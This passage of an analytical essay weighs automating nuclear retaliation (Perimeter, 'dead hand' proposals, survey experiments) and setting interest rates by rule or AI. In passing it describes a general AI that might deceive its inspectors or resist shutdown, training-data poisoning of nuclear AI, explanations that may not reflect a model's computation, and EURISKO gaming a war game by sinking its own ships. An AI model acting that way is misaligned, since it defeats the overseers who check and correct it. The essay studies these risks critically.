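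It is less clear whether a president would use the extra time to deliberate. At the meeting for which Long wrote his essay, one speaker argued that slow human communication can help calm a crisis. The Pentagon's planned alert software is meant to save time for machines as well as people. According to Peck, the Pentagon would prefer results within two seconds and wants direct links to automated command systems.

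The claim about accuracy also needs evidence, since Long gives no error rates for either the current system or an AI replacement. The Pentagon has asked bidders to demonstrate significant improvements over existing tools, which would be a fair test if the comparison included false alarms. New software may also bring new weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that an enemy could tamper with a model's training data and that operators could come to rely too heavily on the model.

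Judging whether a launch is a threat also requires political and military context. Agahi warns that AI may lack this context, and better sensors would not supply it.

### No aims beyond the task

Some people also trust narrow systems because they have no aims beyond their task. A reactor's protection system, for example, cannot deceive the engineers who inspect it or conclude that a shutdown would interfere with some larger plan. A general-purpose AI that pursues open-ended goals might do both. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that AI developers could avoid much of this danger by building many bounded services instead of a single general agent. Bounded systems are also easier to test, because they have fewer inputs and possible actions.

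But limiting a system to one task also limits what it can detect. In 2006, a business jet flying over the Amazon was not transmitting the radio signal that collision avoidance systems need. Neither aircraft's system detected the other plane, and the jet struck a Boeing 737, killing all 154 people on the airliner. A system also doesn't need dangerous goals to fail. In 1960, an American warning system mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. Wiener's worry about machines that learn from war games also applies to narrow systems.

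Designers can let a system detect more by giving it more kinds of data, as Long suggests, but this makes it less narrow and harder to test. Its role may also grow, so the Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies require new tests and authorisation before a support tool is given a riskier role.

### How these systems earned trust

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, used driverless cars to make the general argument to Vaddi. He would always choose a Waymo taxi over an average human driver, and he expects AI to surpass people at much intelligence work within five or ten years. Vaddi agreed that it probably would, but said that using nuclear weapons is a political decision.

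Even setting politics aside, the comparison with cars depends on how people came to trust cars. Four conditions help explain why people trust the machines in this section.

First, narrow systems can be tested many times. Reactors have shut down automatically thousands of times, and Burgess studied 3,000 parole cases. Naval guns have fired at few real missiles, but crews can practise on drones and towed targets.

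Engineers also get quick feedback. They know within seconds whether the control rods have fallen, while employers find out only after months or years whether they hired the right person.

A *stable setting* means that past results remain a good guide. The physics of a reactor doesn't change, and aircraft follow common rules. Naval guns operate in a less stable setting because enemies design new missiles to defeat them.

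Finally, most of these systems have a *safe default*, an action with tolerable consequences that they can take when the situation is unclear. An unnecessary reactor shutdown means some lost electricity, and an unnecessary climb burns a little of an airliner's fuel. Engineers have to make the default safe. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown briefly increased the reactor's power because of a flaw in the control rods. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as planned after an earthquake, but a tsunami then disabled the cooling they still needed.

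A reactor can safely be designed to shut down on a doubtful reading, but a missile system that launches on a doubtful warning could start a nuclear war. A launch system could instead wait by default, which would protect against false alarms. But an enemy might then prevent retaliation by destroying the sensors or cutting communications, and advocates of automatic retaliation want a system that would respond even then.

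## The case for automatic nuclear retaliation

A state threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating may achieve nothing. It would not bring back the dead, it would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, and it might provoke further strikes on the survivors. A leader could reasonably decide not to retaliate, and an enemy who expects this may not take the threat seriously.

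Strategists call this a commitment problem. The state would be safer if it could bind itself in advance to retaliate, which it may not want to do when the time comes. This would make its threat more credible, meaning that the target would think the state more likely to carry it out. Supporters of automatic retaliation would use a machine to bind the state.

### Giving up the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of the theory of threats around 1960, argued that giving up options can strengthen a bargaining position. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has less reason to press it. A leader cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy both sides, but can credibly create a risk of one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example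 of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, and the other may give in to avoid the risk that both fall.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His "Doomsday Machine" was a buried device that could destroy all human life, wired to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device. Kahn thought an enemy would find the machine frightening and hard to doubt. He rejected it because nobody could control it, so one malfunction or miscalculation would kill everyone.

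Kahn later compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window will win if the other driver sees this and has not done the same.

A computer could make the threat of nuclear retaliation more credible by removing the human choice to back down. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

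How much a state gains from making retaliation automatic depends on how much its enemy doubted the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack would bring an enemy a gain of 1 and retaliation would bring it a loss of 100. The enemy can expect to gain from attacking only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 per cent. A calculating enemy would already be deterred by a 50 per cent chance, so raising it to 100 per cent would make no difference. Automation matters most if the enemy thinks it could prevent retaliation almost entirely, for example by killing the leaders and cutting their communications before they can give an order. Soviet planners feared an American strike of this kind.

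### How Perimeter was meant to work

The best-known accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet answer to this fear, come from the American journalists Nicholas Thompson and David Hoffman. Both relied on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. The steps below combine Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) with a passage from Hoffman's book quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*.

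1. In a crisis, a senior leader who fears an attack switches the system on. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring ground tremors, radiation and air pressure.
3. If they detect explosions, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because leaders who could order retaliation are presumably alive.
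4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officers can fire command rockets, which fly across the country broadcasting a launch signal to the surviving missiles.

This version still has a person in the loop, but the officers in the bunker would know almost nothing except that the three conditions were met, and they would have nobody to ask. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet planners also drew up a version without the officers but dropped it because they thought it was too risky.

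The command rockets are the best-documented part of the system. Bruce Blair, whose launch timetable appeared earlier, described the system publicly in 1993 after interviewing Russian scientists who had developed it. According to The Independent, he reported that American intelligence had monitored two Soviet launches 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. The first was a communications rocket, and the second was an SS-18 missile fired by remote control.

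Such rockets do not by themselves make a system automatic. The United States had its own, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, from the 1960s, but The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* points out that somebody still had to decide to use them.

Even well-placed sources disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever deployed an automatic trigger. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told the American researcher John Hines in 1993 that his team had designed one (interview notes in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). It would have launched the command rockets when sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. Surikov said that his director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei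 Korobushin, so it "was never realized". Hines noted that Korobushin himself had "revealed" the system's existence to him some months before.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) shows that the interviewed officials disagreed about whether the Soviets had put an automatic trigger in place. General Andrian Danilevich agreed with Surikov that the Soviets had explored automatic systems and stopped because they were dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the trigger had been in place but was to be activated only in a crisis. According to Rijmenants (2010), Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the party's Central Committee, said that the same rockets had both a manual trigger and an automatic one, which worked only after the leadership had unblocked it. These men were recalling secret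 work years later, often without a tape recorder, and nobody has published the Soviet documents that would show who was right.

Russian officers have said that some form of Perimeter still exists. In 2009, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported that it was in place but on lower alert. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* cites the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty", and a former commander, who said in 2018 that it had been improved. The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned reports of Perimeter as background to Vladimir Putin's 2020 call for continued upgrades to nuclear command and control, but the remarks it quoted did not refer to the system. These reports do not establish whether the present version can launch without its officers. Russia's recent promise of some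 form of human control would be compatible with the version that needs them.

### A reason to wait

The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's claim that the Soviets built Perimeter partly "to deter themselves". A Soviet leader who received a warning of incoming missiles had only minutes to respond, and waiting might mean dying before giving an order. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, no warheads would explode and the system would not launch, but a real attack would bring retaliation even if everyone in the Kremlin was dead. Automating retaliation would thus remove the pressure to launch on warning.

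This is the best argument for Perimeter, and it fits Surikov's account of Soviet fears. He told Hines that well-informed military and civilian leaders did not believe their forces could survive an American attack and respond effectively, so they leaned towards striking first in a crisis. A leader with more faith in retaliation would have had less reason to strike first. But Surikov's doubts covered the missiles and launchers as well as the communications, and Perimeter addressed only the communications, by delivering a launch order to whatever missiles survived. No one has published evidence that Perimeter led a Soviet leader to wait out a warning.

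The design also protected against some errors. Because it required both nuclear explosions and dead communication links, a satellite that mistook sunlight for a launch could not set it off. But a single event, such as an accidental nuclear explosion or a terrorist nuclear bomb in Moscow, might meet both conditions. RAND lists a false warning of attack from Dead Hand, as the system is popularly known, as one of three main scenarios for unintended nuclear war.

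### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019), two deterrence specialists with long experience in the American nuclear establishment, think the United States may need something similar. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, they start by noting that the time to decide on a response is shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can manoeuvre and flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles might give no warning.

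Lowther and McGiffin consider three solutions. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station weapons close to its adversaries so that they had equally little time to respond, hoping to push them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in each and propose an AI-based command system as a fourth option. They admit that AI is "no panacea" and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go.

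*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the system in more detail. Soon after an election, the new president would review many attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would detect an attack and remind the president of the response chosen for the closest scenario. In automatic mode, the software would match the attack to a response and would itself authorise the launch. A president in a nuclear crisis could switch to automatic and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

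The plan is attractive partly because the president would think about these decisions in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin write that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so they would be learning on the job in a real attack. But manual mode would provide this benefit without automating the order. Their safeguard is also subject to the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Requiring the algorithms to agree reduces false alarms only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and a person called in whenever they disagree would again have too little time to decide.

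Lowther and McGiffin say their system avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president has already chosen the responses. In automatic mode, however, the software would decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it resembled. It would also respond to inbound weapons, whereas Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect explosions. Perimeter gave leaders a way to avoid launch on warning. The American system could automate launch on warning, so the argument that automation lets leaders wait does not apply to it.

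### Submarines, letters and secrets

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied to the first article within a month. In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), he argues that Russia's new weapons change little. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary missile and so leaves more time to respond. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but hardly the Strategic Command headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched off the American coast have threatened Washington for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the mainland cannot destroy them.

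O'Brien also doubts that the software would have good data. An adversary would feed false information to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and networks once the war began. Go is complicated, but a program playing it has accurate data because both players can always see where the stones are.

Submarines protect the weapons, but somebody still has to order their use if the president is dead. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort. In Britain, each new prime minister writes such letters, which are sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. Like Lowther and McGiffin's plan, the letters record a leader's choice in advance, but officers must establish what has happened and carry out the instructions. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also authorised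 commanders to launch in some circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Such delegation risks unauthorised use, and Blair (1993) urged Washington to revoke any such authority.

Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's discussion why the two countries might reasonably differ. He thinks Russia has an automated system because its leaders do not trust their own people to fire, whereas American presidents can be confident that officers will follow an order. But McGuire also worries that AI will make it possible to find submarines, and says the United States cannot count on hiding them over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, in the same discussion, does not think AI is close to doing this. If McGuire is right, O'Brien's reply becomes weaker. But a dead hand that waited for explosions would not replace the submarines, because it would have few weapons left to launch. A system that launched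 on warning might save the land-based missiles, but it would act before anyone had proof of an attack.

The objection to Perimeter as a deterrent is that the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a system cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Thompson attributes it partly to habit and partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. ABC News reports that when Thompson told the former CIA director James Woolsey about Perimeter, Woolsey said he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible. Perimeter could still reassure Soviet leaders, since they knew about it.

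In Lowther and McGiffin's scenario, the president would announce the switch to automatic retaliation, but the adversary would have to believe the president. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that no state would publish the system's source code, for fear that its enemies would find a weakness. Adversaries also know that a leader could claim to have automated retaliation while keeping control, gaining the deterrent benefit without the risk.

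### Would an automated threat be more frightening?

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, have tested how people react to such a threat. In *Delegating Destruction*, they asked participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

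In the first study, one group read that Putin would make the final decision. A second group read that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on. A third group read a less explicit nuclear threat, which proved less credible and less effective than the other two.

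Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the sentence about who made the final decision was too strong, since a real system might have an override. They removed it from both explicit threats in the second study, which was otherwise nearly identical to the first. They also used the milder wording in the third study, on Members of Parliament (MPs). Because they could recruit only 117 MPs, they showed each MP both threats, in random order.

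| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the UK public | About 1,060 members of the UK public | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent for both threats |
| Support for intervening | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
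| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. Between 42 and 47 per cent of people in each group still supported intervention. The automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending compared with the ordinary nuclear threat.

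Oddly, the MPs found the automated threat no more believable, yet were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine. The experiment did not test either explanation. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten people in this sample.

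Together, the studies are fair evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective, though it does not always do so. They measure how people perceive an invader's threat, and they assume there is no problem proving that the machine is on. They do not show that automation prevents war. The threat in the scenario protects a conquest, and leaders who expected it to work might be more willing to invade. The studies also do not test retaliation for a nuclear attack on a state's own territory, where the threat is much easier to believe without a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves advise NATO countries against automating nuclear launch and recommend stronger second-strike forces.

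### Attacks prevented and accidents added

Even a machine that deters attacks would not be worth building if it caused too many accidental launches. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack without automation, *r* the fraction by which automation reduces that chance, and *a* the yearly chance of accidental launch that automation adds. Assuming a deliberate attack and an accidental launch are equally bad, automation reduces the danger only if *p* × *r* is greater than *a*.

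All the numbers in this table are invented. They assume a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of attack, which automation cuts by a fifth.

| | No automation | Automation, fewer accidents | Automation, more accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of deliberate attack | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Added yearly chance of accidental launch | 0 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Total yearly chance | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| Chance of at least one in 40 years | 18.2% | 16.5% | 21.4% |

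In this example, one additional accidental launch per thousand years would cancel out the benefit of automation. The limit is stricter if an attack was already less likely. With a yearly chance of attack of 0.05 per cent, the machine could add no more than one accidental launch in ten thousand years.

Switching the system on only in crises would make the first limit easier to meet. If it was on for 1 per cent of the time, it could have as many as one accident per ten years of running time and still meet that limit. But it would then do little to deter a surprise attack in quiet times, and sensors, communications and people are under the most strain during crises.

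Perimeter's supporters could add another term, *c*, for the mistaken launches that leaders avoid because they don't have to launch immediately. The condition then becomes *p* × *r* + *c* > *a*, and a secret system might satisfy it without deterring anybody. For a system that fires at inbound weapons, *c* would probably be zero. But *r* could be negative if automation encouraged its owner to take more risks, as it might in the Estonian scenario. The assumption that both outcomes are equally bad also favours the machine, because if deterrence failed, a person might still spare the other country's population, whereas the machine would retaliate as programmed.

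### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, but archives could improve some of the estimates. Russian archives could show whether the automatic trigger entered service and whether a leader ever switched Perimeter on instead of preparing to launch. American archives could show whether Perimeter deterred anyone. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States, once it knew about Perimeter, used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If so, war plans and intelligence reports from before and after the discovery should record the change and the reason for it.

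Engineers could estimate the accident rate by running a system for years without connecting it to any weapons and recording each time it would have launched. A single false launch order would be strong evidence against the system, but a few years without one would provide little evidence about a risk as small as one in a thousand. The Pentagon has shown no sign of planning such a trial. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that using AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

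New experiments could also test the original argument more directly. Researchers could ask officials with experience of nuclear planning whether they would recommend a first strike against a state with an automatic system, without telling them whether it was switched on. Other officials would be asked about the same state, but with submarines at sea and commanders authorised to retaliate instead of an automatic system. If both groups were equally unwilling to attack, the automatic system would add a risk of accident without strengthening deterrence.

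## The case for setting interest rates by rule or algorithm

Central bankers have a commitment problem much like the one behind automatic retaliation. They want the public to believe they will keep inflation low, but doing so sometimes puts people out of work, and officials may be unwilling to accept that when the time comes. Under discretion, officials decide case by case, as the Fed's committee does now. Some economists would instead bind them to a policy rule, a formula that sets policy based on economic data and that officials cannot adjust to suit the moment. Others would go further and let an AI system set the rate.

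### Friedman's steady growth of money

Milton Friedman, the best-known American critic of discretion, thought even competent officials would usually act too late. They learn about a recession months after it starts, and their response affects spending only after a further delay, which Friedman called long and variable. By then the economy may already be recovering, in which case the stimulus adds to inflation. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he proposed that the Fed increase the amount of money in the economy by a fixed percentage every year, between 3 and 5, regardless of economic conditions.

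Inflation roughly equals the growth of money, plus the growth of its velocity (how often the average dollar changes hands in a year), minus the growth of output. If the rule sets money growth at 4 per cent, output grows by 3 per cent and velocity stays the same, prices rise by 1 per cent. If velocity instead rises by 3 per cent, prices rise by 4 per cent, and if it falls by 3 per cent, prices fall by 2 per cent.

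The rule therefore works only if velocity is steady or changes predictably. In the early 1980s velocity became erratic, partly because banks were offering new kinds of account, and central banks gave up their targets for money growth. Friedman conceded in 2003 that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success. But he had often said that he would like to replace the Fed with a computer, and that idea lasted longer than his formula.

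### Why officials break good promises

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued more generally that even well-informed officials who want what the public wants will do worse by choosing afresh each time than by following a rule. The paper later helped them win a Nobel prize. One of their examples is a government that announces it will not build dams to protect houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do.

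Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, wages buy less than planned, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Officials can therefore reduce unemployment for a while by allowing more inflation than they promised.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation matches expectations, and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. Officials want 2 per cent inflation and 3 per cent unemployment. They measure the damage by squaring the distance from each goal and adding the two squares.

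| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials keep a promise that people believe | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Officials break a promise that people believe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| People have learned what officials will do | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Officials then return to 2 without warning | 4 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

If people believe the promise of 2 per cent inflation, officials do best by breaking it. Workers and employers expect this and write 3 per cent inflation into their contracts, but then the best choice for officials is 3.5 per cent. Expectations keep rising until they reach 4 per cent, where another surprise would do more harm than good. Unemployment is then back at 5 per cent, and inflation is twice what anyone wanted. Officials cannot easily return to 2 per cent, because an unexpected drop in inflation would push unemployment up to 7 per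 cent.

A rule that officials cannot change would keep the economy in the first row. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules, because the public can easily see when officials deviate from one. They suggested that Congress could legislate rules that took effect only after two years, which would leave little room for surprises.

The argument depends on officials wanting unemployment lower than the economy can sustain. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, thought real central bankers had dealt with the problem by not aiming that low. If officials in the example aimed for 5 per cent unemployment, they would have no reason to break their promise. American inflation also fell from above 13 per cent in 1980 to about 3 per cent in 1983 under Paul Volcker, a Fed chair who was not bound by a formula, though bringing it down caused a deep recession. Kydland and Prescott's logic is a good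 reason to want commitment, but a formula is only one way to get it. Many governments have since tried to get it by giving an independent central bank an inflation target and leaving the interest rate to its judgment.

### Taylor's formula

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, published the most famous interest-rate formula in 1993:

rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

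The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds what it can sustain without pushing up inflation. The first 2 is Taylor's estimate of the interest rate, above inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. The second 2 is the inflation target. With inflation of 4 per cent and an output gap of 1 per cent, the rate is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5 per cent.

Inflation appears twice in the rule, so the interest rate rises by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. If it rose by less than one point, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing would fall just when the economy needed to slow down.

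Taylor found that the formula came close to what the Fed had done between 1987 and 1992, but he didn't want officials to follow it mechanically. The numbers in it are also open to dispute. If the output gap in the example were −1, the rate would be 6.5 per cent. If instead the neutral rate after inflation were 0.5 rather than 2, the formula's rate would be 6 per cent. Nobody can observe either number directly, and economists revise their estimates of the output gap for years. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, showed in 2001 that the formula produces considerably different rates from the data officials had at the time than from the revised data.

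The formula can still expose a disagreement. With inflation on target and no output gap, it gives a rate of 4 per cent. That was the top of the Fed's range in October 2026, even though inflation was above target. If inflation were 3 per cent, the formula would give the same rate only if output were 3 per cent below its sustainable level.

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Fed publish a rule and explain any departure from it, but it did not become law. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, had already told Congress that committing the Fed to a mathematical rule would be a grave mistake.

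### "Milton"

On 26 November 2026, the New York Times published an essay by Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a biography of the former Fed chair Alan Greenspan and a history of the AI company DeepMind. The headline, "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots", refers to the two goals that Congress has given the Fed. Mallaby wrote that because of advances in AI, "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come", and named the system Milton. Three days later, the technology writer Charles Fitzgerald welcomed the essay in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (2026) and was pleased that it praised Milton Friedman and his theory of money.

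Friedman's rule didn't require AI, since a clerk with a calculator could have applied it. AI matters if the system has to take in and interpret far more data than a formula can.

The Fed's recent record also helps explain the timing. Angeloni (2026) points out in *Three Lessons from Jackson Hole for Governments and Central Banks* that inflation has been above the Fed's target for five years. In *Central Banks in a Bind*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from 1 October 2026, Adam Posen, a former Bank of England policymaker, told Mallaby that he thought the Fed was well behind and expected three more rate rises by April. Mallaby asked whether a pause just before the midterm elections would look political. Posen expected most people to consider it prudent, because the Fed had already raised rates against President Trump's loud objections. The question would not arise if rates were set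 by a formula that didn't use the election date.

Fitzgerald has campaigned for a machine-run Fed since 2009. In January, Platformonomics' *Bringing the Federal Reserve into the Agentic Era* (2026) conceded that AI can hallucinate but replied that political appointees often live in a fantasy too. Its sample instructions require the AI agent to follow the Taylor rule by default, justify any departure from it, and consult the Fed's governors. Software would therefore make the decisions with people as advisers, which reverses their current roles.

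People could also stay on the loop. A committee would have weeks between decisions to study the algorithm's choice and stop it, far longer than the operator of a naval gun has. But a committee that could veto any unpopular rate rise would regain its discretion, and the problem that Kydland and Prescott described would return.

### What central banks use now

The European Central Bank (ECB) already uses machine learning to forecast inflation and assess its risks in real time, according to Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* One of its models, which the economist Michele Lenza and colleagues described in 2023, is a quantile regression forest. It consists of many decision trees that each sort past periods into groups with similar economic conditions. To make a forecast, the software finds the groups that match current conditions and looks up how inflation changed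 next in those periods. This produces a range of outcomes with probabilities, which shows whether inflation is more likely to be surprisingly high or surprisingly low.

A forest of this kind cannot forecast inflation higher than any in its training data. This limit is tolerable when the model informs a human council, whose members can consult other models and use their own judgment, but it would be dangerous if the model set the rate alone.

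Other uses are similarly modest. Bossone, in *Towards a new monetary policy framework for the AI age*, lists software that detects shifts in tone in central bankers' speeches. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI and the Fed*, see large potential efficiency gains for the Fed's staff. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, expects AI to "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026). The change he described was better forecasts, which would leave the decision with his committee.

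### A published formula and an opaque model

An algorithmic Fed could set interest rates with either a short formula that anyone can check or a learned model that even its builders cannot fully explain, and the arguments for one often don't hold for the other.

| Possible benefit | Published formula | Opaque learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cannot break their promise | Yes, if the law makes the formula hard to change | Only if nobody can retrain the model or alter its instructions |
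| The public can foresee the decision | Yes, once the data are known | Only by running the same model on the same data |
| Elections don't affect the decision | Yes | Perhaps, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it |
| The decision reflects many kinds of data | No | Yes |
| Legislators can see how much weight jobs get | Yes | Only indirectly, through tests |

Kydland and Prescott's argument supports the formula much better than the learned model. Commitment lowers expected inflation only if people can tell what the central bank has committed to. A government using a learned model could make its commitment clearer by publishing the model and forbidding changes to it for a fixed period. Anyone could then run the model to predict the next decision, even without understanding how it works. But freezing the model would stop it from learning, which is a large part of its appeal.

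Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Fed's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) notes that a model's explanation is just another output and may not describe the computation that produced the decision. As an example of how a hidden flaw could arise, he describes a trading system that trains during decades of falling interest rates and may learn to hold long-term bonds because this was always profitable. When rates start to rise, it keeps holding them and loses money. A model that learned to set interest rates in the same decades might develop a similar tendency to cut them.

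### People adapt to the rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response. This is known as the Lucas critique. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had made the related observation, now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. He was writing about money, and the failure of money supply targets in the 1980s became the standard example.

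Supporters of a published formula can reply that they want people to adapt. If firms know that the central bank will raise rates by 1.5 points for every point of inflation, they have less reason to raise prices in anticipation of inflation. Taylor's formula also responds to inflation itself, so it depends less than Friedman's on a link between inflation and another variable. People also learn the habits of officials who use discretion, so the same objection applies to them.

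A learned model is more exposed, because the behaviour it was trained on can change once it sets policy. Suppose that firms have ignored brief bursts of inflation in the past because they trusted human officials to end them. A model trained on those years would predict that such bursts are harmless. If policy based on that prediction let them continue, firms would stop ignoring them. A reader of the economics site Econlib described a related problem in 2024. An AI is told to keep total spending growing by 4 per cent a year, and it sets policy using a market in which traders bet on that growth. At first the bets reflect what traders know about the economy. But they soon start betting on what the AI will do, and the AI loses the information it was relying on.

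Brunnermeier thinks that AI traders strengthen the case for simple rules. In his scenario, these traders learn to predict the central bank, while the central bank cannot predict them. The journalist Saphir summarises this as AI potentially predicting what central bankers will do before they know it themselves. Discretionary decisions would then no longer surprise the market, and trying to outwit it with fine adjustments would be, in the words of Brunnermeier's slides, "a losing strategy". He recommends that central banks follow blunt rules and stop being deliberately vague.

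The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, was not convinced. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether people are really easier to explain than AI, and whether both sides might use it. He wants more experience and debate before central banks change their policies. Brunnermeier presents his paper as preparation for an extreme scenario, so it is at most a reason to have simple rules ready.

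### Crises and the goals nobody wrote down

Jon Danielsson, who directs a research centre on financial risk at the London School of Economics, objects to giving AI control in a crisis. His argument starts with the shortage of data. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) calculate from a database of past crises that a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. With eight rate-setting meetings a year, a central bank would make eight decisions in a crisis year for every 336 in other years. Each crisis also differs in its details. Regulators realised only afterwards that risky mortgages packaged into complex securities had been the main channel of the 2008 crisis, so nobody could have known beforehand which data to give a machine.

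The second step is that an algorithm needs an objective, but in the worst crises governments decide their objectives as they go. They may agree beforehand that important banks should not fail, but not on which banks to rescue, at whose expense, or how far to stretch the law. World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* adds that if the authorities had known the objectives in advance, the right laws would have been in place and the crisis would probably not have happened.

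Danielsson (2023), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Central Banker*, illustrates the danger with EURISKO, a 1980s program that beat human players in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships. A human admiral knows without being told that this is unacceptable.

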